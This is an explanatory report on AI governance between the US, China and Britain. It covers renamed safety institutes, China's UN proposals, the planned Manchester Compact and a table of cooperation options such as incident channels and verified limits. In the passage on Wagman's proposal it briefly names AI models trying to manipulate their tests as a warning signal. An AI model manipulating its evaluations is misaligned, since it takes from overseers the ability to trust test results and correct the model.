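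Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its safety institute the AI Security Institute. The institute would no longer work on bias or free speech, and it gained a team to study criminal uses of AI. It kept testing whether models could help with biological weapons and hacking, and kept studying loss of control. The change was smaller for frontier developers than the new name suggests.

The United States went further that June, when the Commerce Department told CAISI, the renamed institute, to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and to assess rival countries' models. CAISI remained the US government's main group of experts on testing frontier models, but its new duties make it an awkward partner for Beijing, because the institute that would discuss test methods with Chinese officials also publishes reports on how far Chinese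 models lag behind.

CAISI's position has been unstable. In April 2026, the White House pushed out CAISI's new leader, Collin Burns, four days after he started because he had worked for Anthropic, according to the Asia Society. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations while they carried out Trump's executive order on frontier models. CAISI still published its assessment of China's GLM-5.2 in July, so either the pause was short or it did not cover foreign models.

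Joint testing continued despite these changes. In July 2025, members of the network published an exercise on AI agents that examined fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks. The British and American institutes both worked with OpenAI to test its safeguards that year, and in 2026 they together assessed Kimi K3's hacking skills. Testing a rival's model together helps the allies judge the race but does little to slow it. In December 2025 the network removed "safety" from its name, and it now calls itself a network for AI measurement, evaluation and science.

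### China's proposals for global governance

China wants the United Nations to lead on AI rules. Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and in 2024 China and the United States each co-sponsored the other's UN resolution on AI. In July 2025, three days after the White House published its Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, that would coordinate rules and help poorer countries use AI.

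The proposal offers countries without frontier developers a say in the rules, and China's free open models make the offer more attractive. The United States opposes the whole approach. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN in September 2025 that the country rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that any such organisation should proceed separately from the bilateral talks, if it proceeds at all.

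China has also supported less regulation when that suited it. In September 2026 it signed the Carolina Principles, an American-led agreement among G20 countries that discourages rules written specifically for AI, as Chen reported. Beijing can therefore call for human control of AI in one forum and for few new rules in another. According to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi said in Washington that AI must stay under human control, but also that the two countries should not "guard against each other", which sounds like a reference to American restrictions.

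### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and wants to use the position to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced the plan on 30 November 2026 in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a statement from the UK Prime Minister's Office. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction.

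A parliamentary committee had called in September for a British AI law, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting for international agreement avoids putting British companies at a disadvantage, but it also gives up the chance to lead by example and could delay domestic rules for as long as any major country objects.

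The G20 works by consensus, so the Compact needs the agreement of both the United States and China. Both have now said in some form that humans should stay in control, so agreement on general wording is achievable. Independent checks will be harder to agree on, especially so soon after G20 members signed principles against AI-specific regulation.

### Cooperation without trust

Few people involved expect the two governments to trust each other. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a participant in a long-running unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese experts says the dialogue rests on "mutual interest" rather than trust. A Tsinghua University scholar quoted in AI Safety in China's *China US launch AI dialogue* calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and recommends narrow topics, partly because one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for an attack. Proposals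 for cooperation differ mainly in how much each side has to give up.

| Proposal | What each government does | What the other side must be able to check | Effect on racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel action | Shares methods and acts without conditions | Nothing | Little |
| Common tests | Agrees how to measure extreme risks | How the tests work | Little at first, but limits need them |
| Incident channel | Warns the other about serious failures | Whether it hides incidents | Little, though it lowers the risk of war by mistake |
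| Shared warning signs | Slows specified work when a signal appears | The signals and the slowdown | Could be large near the danger point |
| Verified limits | Keeps below an agreed pace or amount of computing power | Compliance at all times | Potentially the largest |

MacCarthy and Schonander favour parallel action, a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, in which neither government makes its safety measures depend on the other's. Parallel action is easy to start, but it cannot solve a prisoner's dilemma. It works for measures that a country would want anyway, such as keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons.

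The Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposes beginning with methods for testing extreme risks. It compares them to crash tests for cars, but warns that AI tests are immature and that models change after release. The Asia Society thinks nuclear and biological misuse may be the easiest place to start, because neither government wants those abilities to spread. Hacking is more sensitive because each country spies on the other's networks, but Washington put it first in September.

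In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend regular, narrowly scoped meetings about AI incidents, modelled on the two countries' military talks about safety at sea. But such talks can stop during a political crisis, when the governments most need them. China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024.

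Reporting incidents is also a small prisoner's dilemma. Zhang and Du, in the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), note that disclosing a failure hurts whoever discloses it, while everyone benefits from the warning. Suppose that disclosing an incident costs a country $1 billion in embarrassment and exposed weaknesses, but saves each country $0.6 billion. A country that discloses alone loses $0.4 billion, but if each discloses one incident, both gain $0.2 billion. Regular meetings help because a country that hides its incidents can expect to hear less about the other's.

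Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, goes further and proposes that the governments agree in advance on signals that would require specified work to slow or stop before models reach a dangerous ability. Possible signals include AI doing much more AI research by itself, stronger attempts by models to manipulate their tests, and unusual jumps in computing power. Wagman, who used to lead work against money laundering, expects verification to be good enough to make cheating not worth the risk, though not perfect.

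Governments would give up less under this than under a permanent speed limit, since they give up nothing until a signal appears. But Amodei and others say that AI is already speeding up AI research, so negotiators would have to set the threshold for that signal above today's level or slow down immediately. Outsiders can estimate computing power, but they cannot see the other signals without access to the laboratories, and neither country is likely to accept evaluators chosen by the other's companies.

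Verifying limits requires the same access all the time. In Gan's model, fairly light inspection is enough to deter cheating. But the two governments have not yet agreed to any inspection of AI, and each decides what to tell the other through the incident channel.
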